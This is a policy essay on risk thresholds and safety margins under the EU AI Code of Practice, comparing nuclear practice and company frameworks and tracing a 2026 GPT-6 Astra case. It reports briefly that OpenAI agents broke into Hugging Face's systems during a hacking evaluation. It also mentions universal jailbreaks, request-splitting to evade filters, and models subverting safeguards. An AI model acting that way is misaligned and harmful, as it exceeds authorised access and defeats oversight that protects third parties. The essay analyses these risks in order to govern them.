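*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold applies to the harm itself. It might cap how much a model may raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. Once a model reaches a capability threshold, such as being able to guide a non-expert through making a weapon, the developer must add safeguards. The Code's risk tiers are mainly capability thresholds.

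Capability is easier to test than risk, but risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how skilled they are, and how strong society's defences are. If hospitals and laboratories became much better at containing outbreaks, the same model would pose less risk. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that was. They thought this could make some capability thresholds stricter than necessary.

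One proposal is to start with the risk. First, somebody decides how much risk is acceptable. Researchers then build a risk model, which traces the paths from a capability to the harm. They look for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the acceptable level without safeguards, and make that the capability threshold. From then on, the company mainly uses capability tests, which are more reliable than risk estimates.

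Anderljung later became one of the vice-chairs who drafted the Code, and the Code partly follows this plan. Its glossary describes a risk tier as corresponding to "a certain level of systemic risk", but a company does not have to say what that level is. It can skip the first step and begin with the capabilities, and then nobody can check its capability thresholds against a stated risk limit.

Koessler and colleagues did not want risk estimates to settle decisions by themselves while the estimates are so poor. A company whose estimate was above the limit might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests. It might even keep a capability threshold that the estimates suggested was too lax, if the capability had substantial benefits or there were good reasons to distrust the estimates. This is a realistic way to use weak evidence, but a company will nearly always have some reason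 to distrust an inconvenient estimate.

### The case for a public number

The main argument for risk thresholds is that they concern the harm people care about. They also let a regulator compare different dangers. If a company expresses the risks of cyberattacks and biological attacks in expected deaths, anyone can see whether it accepts ten times more risk from one than from the other. The company could also add the two risks, which it cannot do with two capability tiers. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone, without a threshold, would make this comparison possible.

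A limit fixed in advance, like criteria written early, is hard to explain away once the risk has been estimated. It should also last longer than a rule that prescribes particular safeguards, because a company can meet the limit by whatever method works best at the time.

These arguments would support limits that companies set for themselves, but Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set them. An attack could kill people who have no say in a company's Framework. Companies also lack some of the information needed to set limits. They know what their models can do and how customers use them, but governments hold intelligence on how many groups are seeking a weapon and how capable those groups are.

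A common objection to a risk limit is that an AI model, like electricity, has countless uses, and its maker can neither foresee them all nor answer for them. Koessler and colleagues reply that the law already deals with this problem, since causing a harm is not usually enough to make someone liable for it. A regulator could restrict the limit to certain effects. Koessler and colleagues think a limit is most justified where a single event could cause large-scale harm and users get the model directly from its developer.

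Choosing the figure would be harder. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and those limits vary widely. According to a 2020 survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, a British authority treated a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an accident killing 1,000 people as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous goods, and 1 in a million as acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, a Swiss authority set the corresponding limits at 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. A yearly risk of 1 in 10 million would therefore be acceptable under the British limits but 100 times the level the Swiss authority treated as unacceptable.

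The figures suggested for AI vary even more. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), tentatively ties companies' capability levels to yearly probabilities from 0.01% to 0.00000001%, a millionfold range. Its threshold applies to the risk before safeguards, whereas HSE's limits apply to the risk that remains after them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), the template for companies that want to follow the Code, cites a much higher figure from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* as an example of an overall tolerance. That tolerance allows up to a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. At that rate, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years would be about 65%.

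These figures do not directly conflict, because infrastructure damage can be much less serious than the deaths of 1,000 people, but they show how little agreement a regulator could rely on. Copying another industry's method may not help much. Maritime regulators worked out how much benefit should justify one expected death by looking at aviation, which has good accident statistics, and measured that benefit by airlines' revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may leave out much of the value of a scientific advance.

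### How a risk model produces a number

Researchers can estimate the risk of a biological attack by dividing it into stages and asking about each one. Koessler and colleagues give the example of five stages, all of which must succeed for the attack to succeed: having the idea, acquiring the material, producing more of it, preparing it for use, and releasing it.

Suppose an attacker without AI has a 20% chance of getting through each of an attack's five stages. The chance of completing the attack is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If a model raises the chance at each stage to 30%, the chance of completing the attack rises to about 0.24%. The model has added roughly 0.2 percentage points, but it has made the attack almost eight times as likely to succeed.

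Dividing up the estimate makes it harder to manipulate, because a company can give each stage to a different assessor and no one person can easily produce the total the company wants. But the errors multiply along with the probabilities. If all five assessors overestimate by 60%, the final estimate is about ten times too high. The calculation also assumes the stages are independent, although an attacker who is good at one stage may well be good at the others.

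To get figures for each stage, a company can give experts a model's test results and ask them to estimate probabilities. This method is attracting interest, and METR's template lists a 2025 paper whose title describes it, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. The template also lists *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which starts from the kind of analysis engineers developed for reactors and other hazardous plants. Because the Code expects state-of-the-art risk modelling, signatories may have to adopt such methods as they improve. For now, a company may map the path to a disaster without attaching a probability to each step.

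Suppose, as an invented example, that two groups a year worldwide attempt an attack that would kill at least 50 people, and that experts think a new model would raise each attempt's chance of success by between 0.01 and 1 percentage points. The model would then add between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50 to the yearly chance of a successful attack. HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is 1 in 5,000 a year, so the added risk could be anywhere from about that limit to about 100 times it.

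| Added chance of success per attempt | Added chance of an attack a year | Compared with HSE's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 5,000 | Exactly at the limit |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500 | 10 times the limit |
| 1% | 1 in 50 | 100 times the limit |

Even if all the experts agreed on the limit, they could still disagree about whether the model was barely tolerable or should never have been released. The number of attempts is also a guess. If it could be anywhere from one to four a year, the estimated risk ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 25. The lowest figure, from the most optimistic expert, is half the limit.

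Waiting for evidence would not settle the argument quickly. Even if the most pessimistic expert is right, there is about an 82% chance that the model will not cause any of 20 attempts over ten years to succeed. A company could therefore point to a perfect record over that decade even though its model was 100 times over the limit.

HSE set its figure for a single site, and a regulator would have to decide the equivalent for AI. If ten models each added a risk of 1 in 5,000, together they would add about 1 in 500. The US regulator of rocket launches once had separate limits for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, each about 30 in a million. It later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. An AI regulator could likewise set one limit for the whole industry and divide it among providers, though each new provider would reduce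 the others' shares.

The period a limit covers also matters. Koessler and colleagues note that 12 months would suit companies' planning, but a terrorist group might take several years to develop a biological weapon, so the harm would fall outside that period. The regulator also has to choose a baseline, because a model can add to a danger that already exists. If companies may count the AI systems they expect from competitors as part of the existing danger, each can behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

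### What nuclear engineers knew

The strongest objection to numerical limits is that AI has nothing like the evidence behind a nuclear risk analysis. Engineers estimate the chance of a reactor accident by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. They can test many of these parts and collect records from other plants. They analyse a particular design, and the operator may not change it significantly without reviewing its safety.

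AI developers have few incidents to learn from, and Koessler and colleagues add that researchers poorly understand how the systems work and why they fail. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, compared its levels of danger with laboratory biosafety levels. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, but Anthropic's higher levels described "systems that have never been built before". The company likened defining them to "building the airplane while flying it".

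Two other differences are harder to overcome with more data. A model can become more capable after the assessment, when its developer gives it new tools or lets it compute for longer before it answers. Most of the dangers also involve people who adapt. An attacker who finds one route blocked will look for another, and may try more often after hearing that somebody else succeeded, whereas an earthquake does not get stronger because engineers have reinforced a building.

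Supporters of numerical limits can reply that nuclear limits also came before good data. In 1990, Michael Barnes proposed that a nuclear accident causing a hundred or more deaths should happen no more than once in 100,000 years. The world's power reactors had by then run for fewer than 10,000 years in total, so he could not have derived the figure from accident records. It was a judgement about what the public should have to tolerate, and engineers then had to work out how to show that a plant met the limit.

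This is a good reply to the claim that authorities cannot choose a limit yet. How many deaths a society will risk for the benefits of AI is a political question that better data would not answer. But the reply does not help a company show that it has met the limit. In 1990, nuclear engineers could break a very rare accident down into more common failures that they had seen. An AI company can also divide an attack into stages, but it has no comparable record of how often attackers get through each one.

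A limit that companies cannot reliably test against would still have some use. It would give the experts in the invented case something specific to disagree about, and the AI Office could ask why a company thought 0.01% more plausible than 1%. But a rule that forbade release above 1 in 5,000 would mostly favour the companies that found the most optimistic experts. Koessler and colleagues accept that regulators might have to produce their own risk estimates to prevent this.

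The Code may gradually improve the evidence by requiring companies to report serious incidents. A company must report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten for a death. The reports must describe the chain of events and eventually analyse the root cause, and they should include any data on near misses that seem connected. Koessler and colleagues had also recommended collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm to improve the evidence. Disasters will hopefully remain too rare for researchers to calculate their frequency directly, so researchers will depend on evidence about the events leading up to failed attacks.

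### The margin clause

Because assessments may be wrong, Measure 4.1 requires a company to apply its acceptance criteria with a safety margin. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and take into account possible limitations, changes and uncertainties.

The Code's safety margin must account for uncertainty about three things. The first is the source of the risk, since a model's capabilities may improve after the assessment. The second is the assessment itself. Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, a problem known as under-elicitation, and a company should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. The third is the safeguards, which users might get around or switch off and the model itself might subvert.

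This is a sensible list of what can go wrong, but the clause doesn't specify how large the margin should be or how to calculate it. The glossary's broad definition of "appropriate" doesn't help much. In the rules for similarly safe models, Appendix 2 requires a "sufficiently wide" margin for measurement errors and missing information, also without a figure. The company must describe its margins in the Model Report, so the AI Office can at least see what it chose.

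The clause is also hard to apply when companies estimate risk in words. If a company rates a risk "moderate" and its limit is "high", the margin is one label, and there is no way to tell whether that covers a twofold error or a hundredfold one.

With a wide margin, a company will hold back some safe models, and with a narrow one it will release some dangerous ones, so it has to decide which mistake would be worse. Koessler and colleagues count this decision among the value judgements behind any limit. If releasing a dangerous model would do 100 times as much damage as withholding a safe one, the company should withhold any model with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. A company that thought the two mistakes equally bad would withhold a model only if the chance was above 50%, and both companies could honestly call their margins appropriate.

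The AI Office could make the clause more precise without setting a margin for every test. It could specify how confident a company must be that its model is below the limit, such as 95% or 99%, and let the company calculate the margin needed. Companies would still argue about the calculation, but they would no longer decide how much uncertainty the public must accept.

### A margin in test points

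Companies usually measure capability with tests, so in practice a margin may be a number of points on a test. Suppose a company's tier for cyber offence begins at 50% on a set of hacking tasks, and its new model scores 30%. The company wants to know whether a 20-point margin is enough.

| Item | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Model's score | 30 |
| Allowance for weak testing | 10 |
| Allowance for later improvement | 8 |
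| Allowance for sampling error | 5 |
| Score with the margin | 53 |

With the margin, the model is above 50% and fails. The company has to treat it as though it had reached the tier.

It would pass under a different but respectable calculation. Statisticians often combine independent errors by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root, because such errors rarely all go the same way. That gives a margin of about 14 points and a score of 44%. However, this method would be wrong for the two largest allowances, because weak testing and later improvement both push the true figure upwards. Adding them is safer, but the Code contains no instruction to do so.

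More testing would shrink only part of the margin. A test of 320 tasks would give a sampling error of roughly 5 points at the usual 95% confidence level. To bring the total below 50%, the company would need more than 2,000 tasks. It would be much easier to argue that the testers had been thorough enough to justify an allowance of 6 points instead of 10, which would bring the total down to 49%. The company might be right, but its decision would then depend on a figure that its own staff had estimated from little evidence.

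The table also leaves out the possibility that safeguards fail, because the test measures what the model can do without them. If the company believes that its filters stop 99% of harmful requests but they really stop 95%, five times as many get through than it expects. The company can't express that error as points on the hacking test, so it has to allow for safeguard failure separately.

There is a deeper problem with counting in points, which is that they are not units of risk. METR's template warns companies that there is no clear mapping from scores on standard tests to the capacity for real-world harm. Suppose a real attack takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the test measures how often the model completes a single step:

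| Score on single steps | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Going from 50% to 60% adds half a percentage point to the chance of a successful attack, while going from 90% to 99% adds 55 points. A margin of 10 points could therefore be ample for one model and nearly worthless for another. A 20-point improvement on biology questions might also add little risk if the real obstacle to an attack remained the laboratory work, which the test did not cover.

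Different tests have different scales, so the AI Office cannot compare one company's margin of 15 points with another's margin of 20. It would need to know how each company thinks its score relates to harm, which again requires a risk model.

### Margins in nuclear design

Nuclear engineers have more than one kind of margin, and one kind comes from conservative assumptions. When they check whether a reactor could survive a fault, they assume, for example, that the fault begins at the worst point in the reactor's permitted operating range and that one of the safety systems has a failed component. If the design withstands the fault under those conditions, it should do so more easily under ordinary ones.

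They then compare the result with a physical limit. In the United States, the metal tubes around the fuel must not get hotter than 1,204°C if the reactor loses its cooling water, because above that temperature they become brittle and react increasingly fast with steam. The margin is the number of degrees between the result and that limit. Engineers can heat the same metal in a laboratory and observe what happens as it approaches the limit, but nobody can run a comparable experiment on a terrorist attack.

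Under ONR's principles, designers should plan for earthquakes, floods and other natural hazards so severe that, on a conservative estimate, the chance of a worse one in any year is no more than 1 in 10,000. A plant that ran for 60 years would have about a 0.6% chance of experiencing a worse one. Nobody has 10,000 years of measurements, so specialists extrapolate from shorter records and from traces that past events left in the ground. Nuclear safety therefore also depends on uncertain estimates of rare events, although the pattern of earthquakes in a region changes much less over a decade than AI models do.

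As well as the estimate, ONR expects designers to look for "cliff edges", where conditions slightly worse than the design allowed for would have far worse consequences. The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had one. Its operator had allowed for a tsunami of about 6 metres, and in March 2011 one of about 14 metres arrived. The water flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment, and three reactor cores melted. Generators on higher ground might have kept running even though the operator had badly underestimated the wave.

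AI safeguards can have cliff edges as well, for example when someone finds a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any subject. Suppose a company assumes its filters stop 99% of harmful requests and judges that stopping 95% would be safe enough. It has a fivefold margin. If someone then published a jailbreak that defeated the filters completely, 100 times as many harmful requests would get through as the company had assumed. Under METR's template, a company must verify before release that thousands of hours of deliberate attacks on its safeguards for chemical and biological weapons have not produced a universal jailbreak.

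The Code does not explicitly require companies to search for cliff edges. The closest requirement is in Measure 7.2, which makes a company list the conditions that would invalidate its argument. The company could simply write that the argument fails if a universal jailbreak appears. A nuclear designer who found an equivalent weakness would normally have to explain why removing it was not practicable.

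The most useful lesson from nuclear design for people who cannot measure risk well may be to add a second, independent safeguard, which protects against a mistake in the estimate whatever its size. Koessler and colleagues similarly suggest setting capability thresholds using risk estimates together with redundancy, several layers of defence and systems that fail safely. These safeguards can be used without deciding whether the chance of an attack is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50.

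### From Anthropic's buffer to today's wording

Anthropic made an early attempt to give an AI margin a measurable size in its 2023 policy, before the Code existed. It measured the margin in effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic intended its tests to give a warning while the model was still well short of the dangerous level, so that further training could not take the model past that level before the next test.

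Under METR's template, companies run light tests each time effective compute doubles. Suppose the warning is set to go off at a quarter of the compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that just avoids the warning at one test will set it off at the next, when it has only about half the dangerous amount. The company then has another doubling in which to stop or add safeguards.

A company knows how much compute it is using, so it can keep to a buffer measured in compute more reliably than to one measured in test points. But it is hard to know how much compute makes a model dangerous. Nobody can be sure how much capability the next doubling of compute will bring, and a model can also improve after training without using much more compute.

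Anthropic no longer uses the 2023 buffer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the first full replacement of the 2023 policy, took effect in October of that year. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, the research group where Koessler and her co-authors worked, describes a much larger change in February 2026. The original policy had combined fixed capability levels with a promise to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, and version 3.0 replaced that structure. Version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and has long sections on Risk Reports and their review by outsiders. A written report can cover more kinds of uncertainty than a single buffer could, but outsiders can less easily see when a margin in a written argument has shrunk.

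METR's template shows how a company might put the Code's margin clause into its Framework. It follows the clause's wording closely and names the same three areas of uncertainty. It commits the company to margins that are "appropriate for each systemic risk" but, like the Code, does not specify their size.

The template gives more detail on why safeguards might fail. Attackers may rephrase a harmful request to look innocent, or split it into harmless parts and give them to different models. Monitoring may miss misuse, or catch it only after serious harm. The strongest security measures the template mentions, designed to prevent theft by the most capable states, do not fully exist yet. The company promises to consider such limitations when it sets its margin.

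For chemical and biological weapons, the template names three models whose developers had decided, as a precaution, that they might have reached a dangerous tier. Any model that does about as well on similar tests counts as having reached that tier unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study with people, suggests otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which no longer has to invent a number of points to add as an allowance for weak testing. The method works only after some company has built a model that it cannot show to be safe.

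When METR revised the template in November 2025, it left the wording on margins almost unchanged. It also added a warning that it did not believe the document was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. A company that copied the text would have a margin clause that resembled the Code's, but would still have to do the difficult work of setting a margin.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses an early warning as its margin. It defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a severe risk without safeguards, and sets "alert thresholds" below them. The alert should go off if the model might reach the critical level before Google next assesses it fully. Google calls the gap between the two levels a "safety buffer" and says it may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress speeds up. It publishes no figure for the buffer and acknowledges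 that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Google also varies its caution by type of risk. It generally tests conservatively, because an attacker might try harder than its testers did to draw out a dangerous ability. It makes an exception for the ability to speed up AI research. Google does not expect anyone else to try much harder than it does to draw out that ability, so it may use its own experience of working with the model as evidence. This seems reasonable as long as Google's researchers notice how much the model is helping them.

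If a model sets off an alert but Google finds that it is still far from the critical level and that its risks are acceptable, Google may move the alert so that the buffer "remains appropriate". This may be right if the alert went off too early. But without a figure for the buffer, readers of the public Framework could not tell whether Google had corrected a bad warning or reduced its margin.

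## What providers' criteria say and what happened when models reached them

A signatory sends its full Framework to the AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is the "publicly available summary" of the Framework OpenAI wrote for the Code. The full Framework may contain stricter limits than the summary, or exceptions the summary leaves out.

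OpenAI also has an older document, the Preparedness Framework, which guides its own decisions about severe risks. The two documents overlap, but their definitions can differ, and OpenAI says its internal practices sometimes go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI relied on the Preparedness Framework when it explained in September 2026 why it would release GPT-6 Astra, a model with exceptional hacking abilities.

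### Tiers in words and limits in numbers

OpenAI's summary covers harms that include a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI gives no figure for how likely such harm may be. HSE's limit for major industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a probability of 1 in 5,000 a year.

OpenAI has three tiers for cyber offence. A Tier 1 model helps an attacker about as much as public sources do, or gives technical help with known methods. A Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks for small groups, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

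People could disagree about how many systems count as "many". OpenAI narrows the question by choosing test scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a new tier, but its sections on tiers and risk acceptance do not give the scores. Even with these scores, the final decision is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

In its tiers for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the help a Tier 2 model gives to novices with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year is useful because if the comparison were with today's tools, every new model from any company would raise the baseline, and the next model would seem to add less danger.

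OpenAI's summary has no tiers for harmful manipulation. The company calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but the Code requires tiers for all four specified risks. Unless the unredacted Framework has them, OpenAI's criteria are incomplete. The loss-of-control tiers are provisional, except those for a model's ability to improve AI systems.

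xAI has published actual numbers. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, it required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. For loss of control, it required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model knowingly makes false statements under pressure.

These limits are easy to check, but neither is a limit on risk. If a model answers 5% of restricted requests and each attempt is independent, somebody who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one answer. The same 5% rate could be harmless in a weak model and disastrous in one that can guide a novice through laboratory work. It is also hard to see how a dishonesty rate of 49% would show that the risk of losing control was acceptable.

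The other large signatories mostly state their criteria in words. Microsoft's February 2025 document, also called the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out four levels of risk, from low to critical. Google uses critical capability levels with alerts below them, and Anthropic now argues much of its case in Risk Reports.

| Company | How it identifies a dangerous model | What follows |
|---|---|---|
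| OpenAI (Preparedness Framework, 2025) | High and Critical capability levels | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical |
| Google (2026) | Critical capability levels, with earlier alerts | Closer assessment, then safeguards if the risk is not acceptable |
| Anthropic (2026) | Capabilities and safeguards weighed in Risk Reports | Stronger safeguards, but no general promise to pause |
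| Microsoft (2025) | Low, medium, high and critical risk | Further review and safeguards at high or critical |
| xAI (2025) | Rates of harmful answers and dishonesty in tests | No release above the limit |

A regulator could not rank these companies by the amount of risk they accept. Comparison is difficult even for a single hazard. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that providers have considerable discretion, and that their biological evaluations use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. The common scale in the Code's second draft was meant to solve part of this problem.

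### Who makes the decision

Each company decides for itself whether its model has passed. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided. At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates decide. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and senior management decides, with oversight from a board committee.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from November 2026, the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This wording does not specify which decisions must go to either body.

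It also matters who prepares the evidence. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained. If the report was right, OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks shortly before its models posed the hardest case yet.

The Code requires companies to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the system works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) offers a checklist for doing this and identifies the allocation as the part of the Code's rules on responsibility that most needs clarification. A clear allocation would make it easier to find out who approved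 a bad decision, but everyone with a vote would still work for the company or sit on its board.

The Code requires companies to judge the overall risk as well as each risk separately, and published criteria are weakest on the overall risk. OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category and allows for safety margins, but its sections on acceptance contain no method for combining the categories. xAI's two rates cannot sensibly be added together. Anthropic's Risk Reports are supposed to assess the overall level of risk, but the assessment is an argument in prose, so readers have no fixed total to compare it with.

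### Marginal-risk clauses

Some companies have reserved the right to relax their safeguards in response to competitors. OpenAI added a marginal-risk clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

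OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the clause's conditions. Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed and conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause in a footnote. If another company passed a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would add little to the danger. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government for regulation.

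The argument for such clauses is reasonable in an extreme case. If anyone can download a model that gives full instructions for a particular attack, a second company's safeguards against giving the same instructions no longer keep that information out of circulation. They may inconvenience its customers without stopping any attackers.

But the clause ties the company's limit to the conduct of its least careful competitor. Suppose every company may relax its safeguards if this adds no more than a fifth to the existing risk. The first company raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1.2 in 10,000, and the next measures its addition against that higher figure. After ten such steps, each adding a fifth, the risk is more than six times what it was.

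OpenAI's conditions would slow this process. If it really assessed the effect on overall risk each time, it might refuse the later steps. Staying "more protective" than a rival is a weaker condition, because if the rival has almost no safeguards, a company can satisfy it with only slightly better ones.

OpenAI would also have practical difficulty judging a competitor's safeguards. It can test the competitor's public model, but it cannot see the company's monitoring, the accounts it has banned or the attacks it has stopped, so it might mistake safeguards it cannot see for missing ones. The AI Office is better placed to judge because it receives unredacted documents from all the signatories, but it may know much less about a company that has not signed the Code.

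UK safety law has no obvious equivalent. An offshore operator cannot leave out a shutdown valve because the neighbouring platform has none. The comparison is imperfect because each platform without a valve adds its own risk, whereas a second model may add little if an attacker can already get the same help from the first. But this is an argument that a safeguard would prevent little harm, and under ALARP the operator would have to prove it.

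### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more fundamental change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the paused company would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

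Whether this argument is right depends mainly on what the other companies would do. If they carried on at the same speed, a pause might do little except remove a cautious company from the competition. If the pause persuaded governments to act, or led customers and investors to ask why other companies had not stopped, it could achieve a great deal. No frontier developer has paused for long enough to find out. Any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can also make this argument, and probably they all think so.

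Anthropic made this change before announcing that any model had reached a level that would have required it to pause, so it did not drop the promise in order to release a model that had publicly failed the test. But a company makes such a promise early to bind itself later, when it has more to lose by stopping. If it withdraws the promise as its models approach the danger it had in mind, it loses much of that benefit, even if it has good reasons.

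Anthropic limited access to its next major model, Claude Mythos, which had strong hacking abilities, to selected partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. It wanted to reduce misuse and give defenders time to prepare. According to an article on Mondaq, vetted users and staged access are among the safeguards the Code suggests. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting access, but it had not said that the model's risks were unacceptable, so the release did not show what it would do without the promise. The hard case would be a model whose risks it considered unacceptable while a competitor was only weeks behind.

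In that case, Measure 4.2 would require Anthropic, which has signed the Code, to stop until the risks were acceptable. The measure has no exception for a company without a lead over its competitors. Anthropic's commitment to the EU is therefore stricter than the published policy it now follows elsewhere, unless it writes its acceptance criteria so that a risk is acceptable when competitors already create it.

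### What the AI Office told signatories

The AI Office addressed that possibility on 17 July 2026 at the fourth meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, where it discusses the Code with the companies that have signed. It published its account of the meeting on 3 August. According to Maiziere (2026), in *Dispatch from Brussels*, a newsletter from the trade association techUK, the Office said companies could rely on a marginal-risk clause only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate evidence and procedural safeguards.

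Maiziere advised signatories to read this carefully because it makes the clause much narrower than some descriptions suggest. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* gives a similar account. Neither reports what would count as exceptional. A single reckless release might qualify today, but if several companies had released unsafe models, the circumstances would no longer be exceptional in the ordinary sense.

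The AI Office has accepted the clause in principle, so the same risk could be unacceptable one year and acceptable the next because a competitor behaved badly. The more natural reading of Measure 4.2 would be that a competitor's conduct is irrelevant. The AI Office does insist on evidence, which should at least stop a company from relying on the clause because of rumours about a rival's model.

It is unclear how binding the statement is, because an account of a meeting may not count as the guidance that signatories agree to read with the Code. A company that ignored it would still have trouble claiming later that it had not known the Office's view.

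### GPT-6 Astra reaches the top tier

OpenAI's criteria were tested more directly in August 2026, when OpenAI found that its model Astra might have reached the highest level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was still changing its research systems in response to a break-in a few weeks earlier, when OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking evaluation. Those agents were not running on Astra.

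| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Named Astra its first Critical model and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |

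OpenAI had changed the promises that applied to Astra since first writing them. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI scored each model again after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if the new score was medium or lower, and continue developing one only if that score was high or lower.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed the two lower levels and the second score. OpenAI would instead ask whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A well-protected model could pass under either version, but the older version required OpenAI to rate the remaining risk on a scale.

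Two outside commentaries criticized the new framework. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* conceded that every serious model would reach at least medium, but argued that the lower levels had helped people think about how dangerous a model was. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible, but said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

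OpenAI made these changes 16 months before it announced that Astra might be Critical, so it did not make them to let Astra pass. The definition of Critical stayed the same in August and September. It is demanding, and almost word for word the same as Tier 3 in OpenAI's public summary for the Code. The tier worked as intended in that OpenAI applied it to its own flagship at some commercial cost.

The evidence that Astra had reached the level was strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones. Astra also did well on this test, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

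It is less clear that OpenAI kept its promise, in the 2025 framework, to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It had not written that standard in advance. In its summary for the Code, OpenAI also says that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. On that approach, the promise applied from 7 August.

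OpenAI explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its new controls. The controls included isolated test environments, better protection against theft of the model, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI wrote these controls when the model already existed, which advance criteria are supposed to prevent, though it could say that they were the Critical safeguards and that it had therefore specified them in time.

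The two-week pause is also weaker evidence for the tiers than it first appears. OpenAI says it paused training after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its research systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down. The break-in may have contributed more to the pause than the framework's criteria did.

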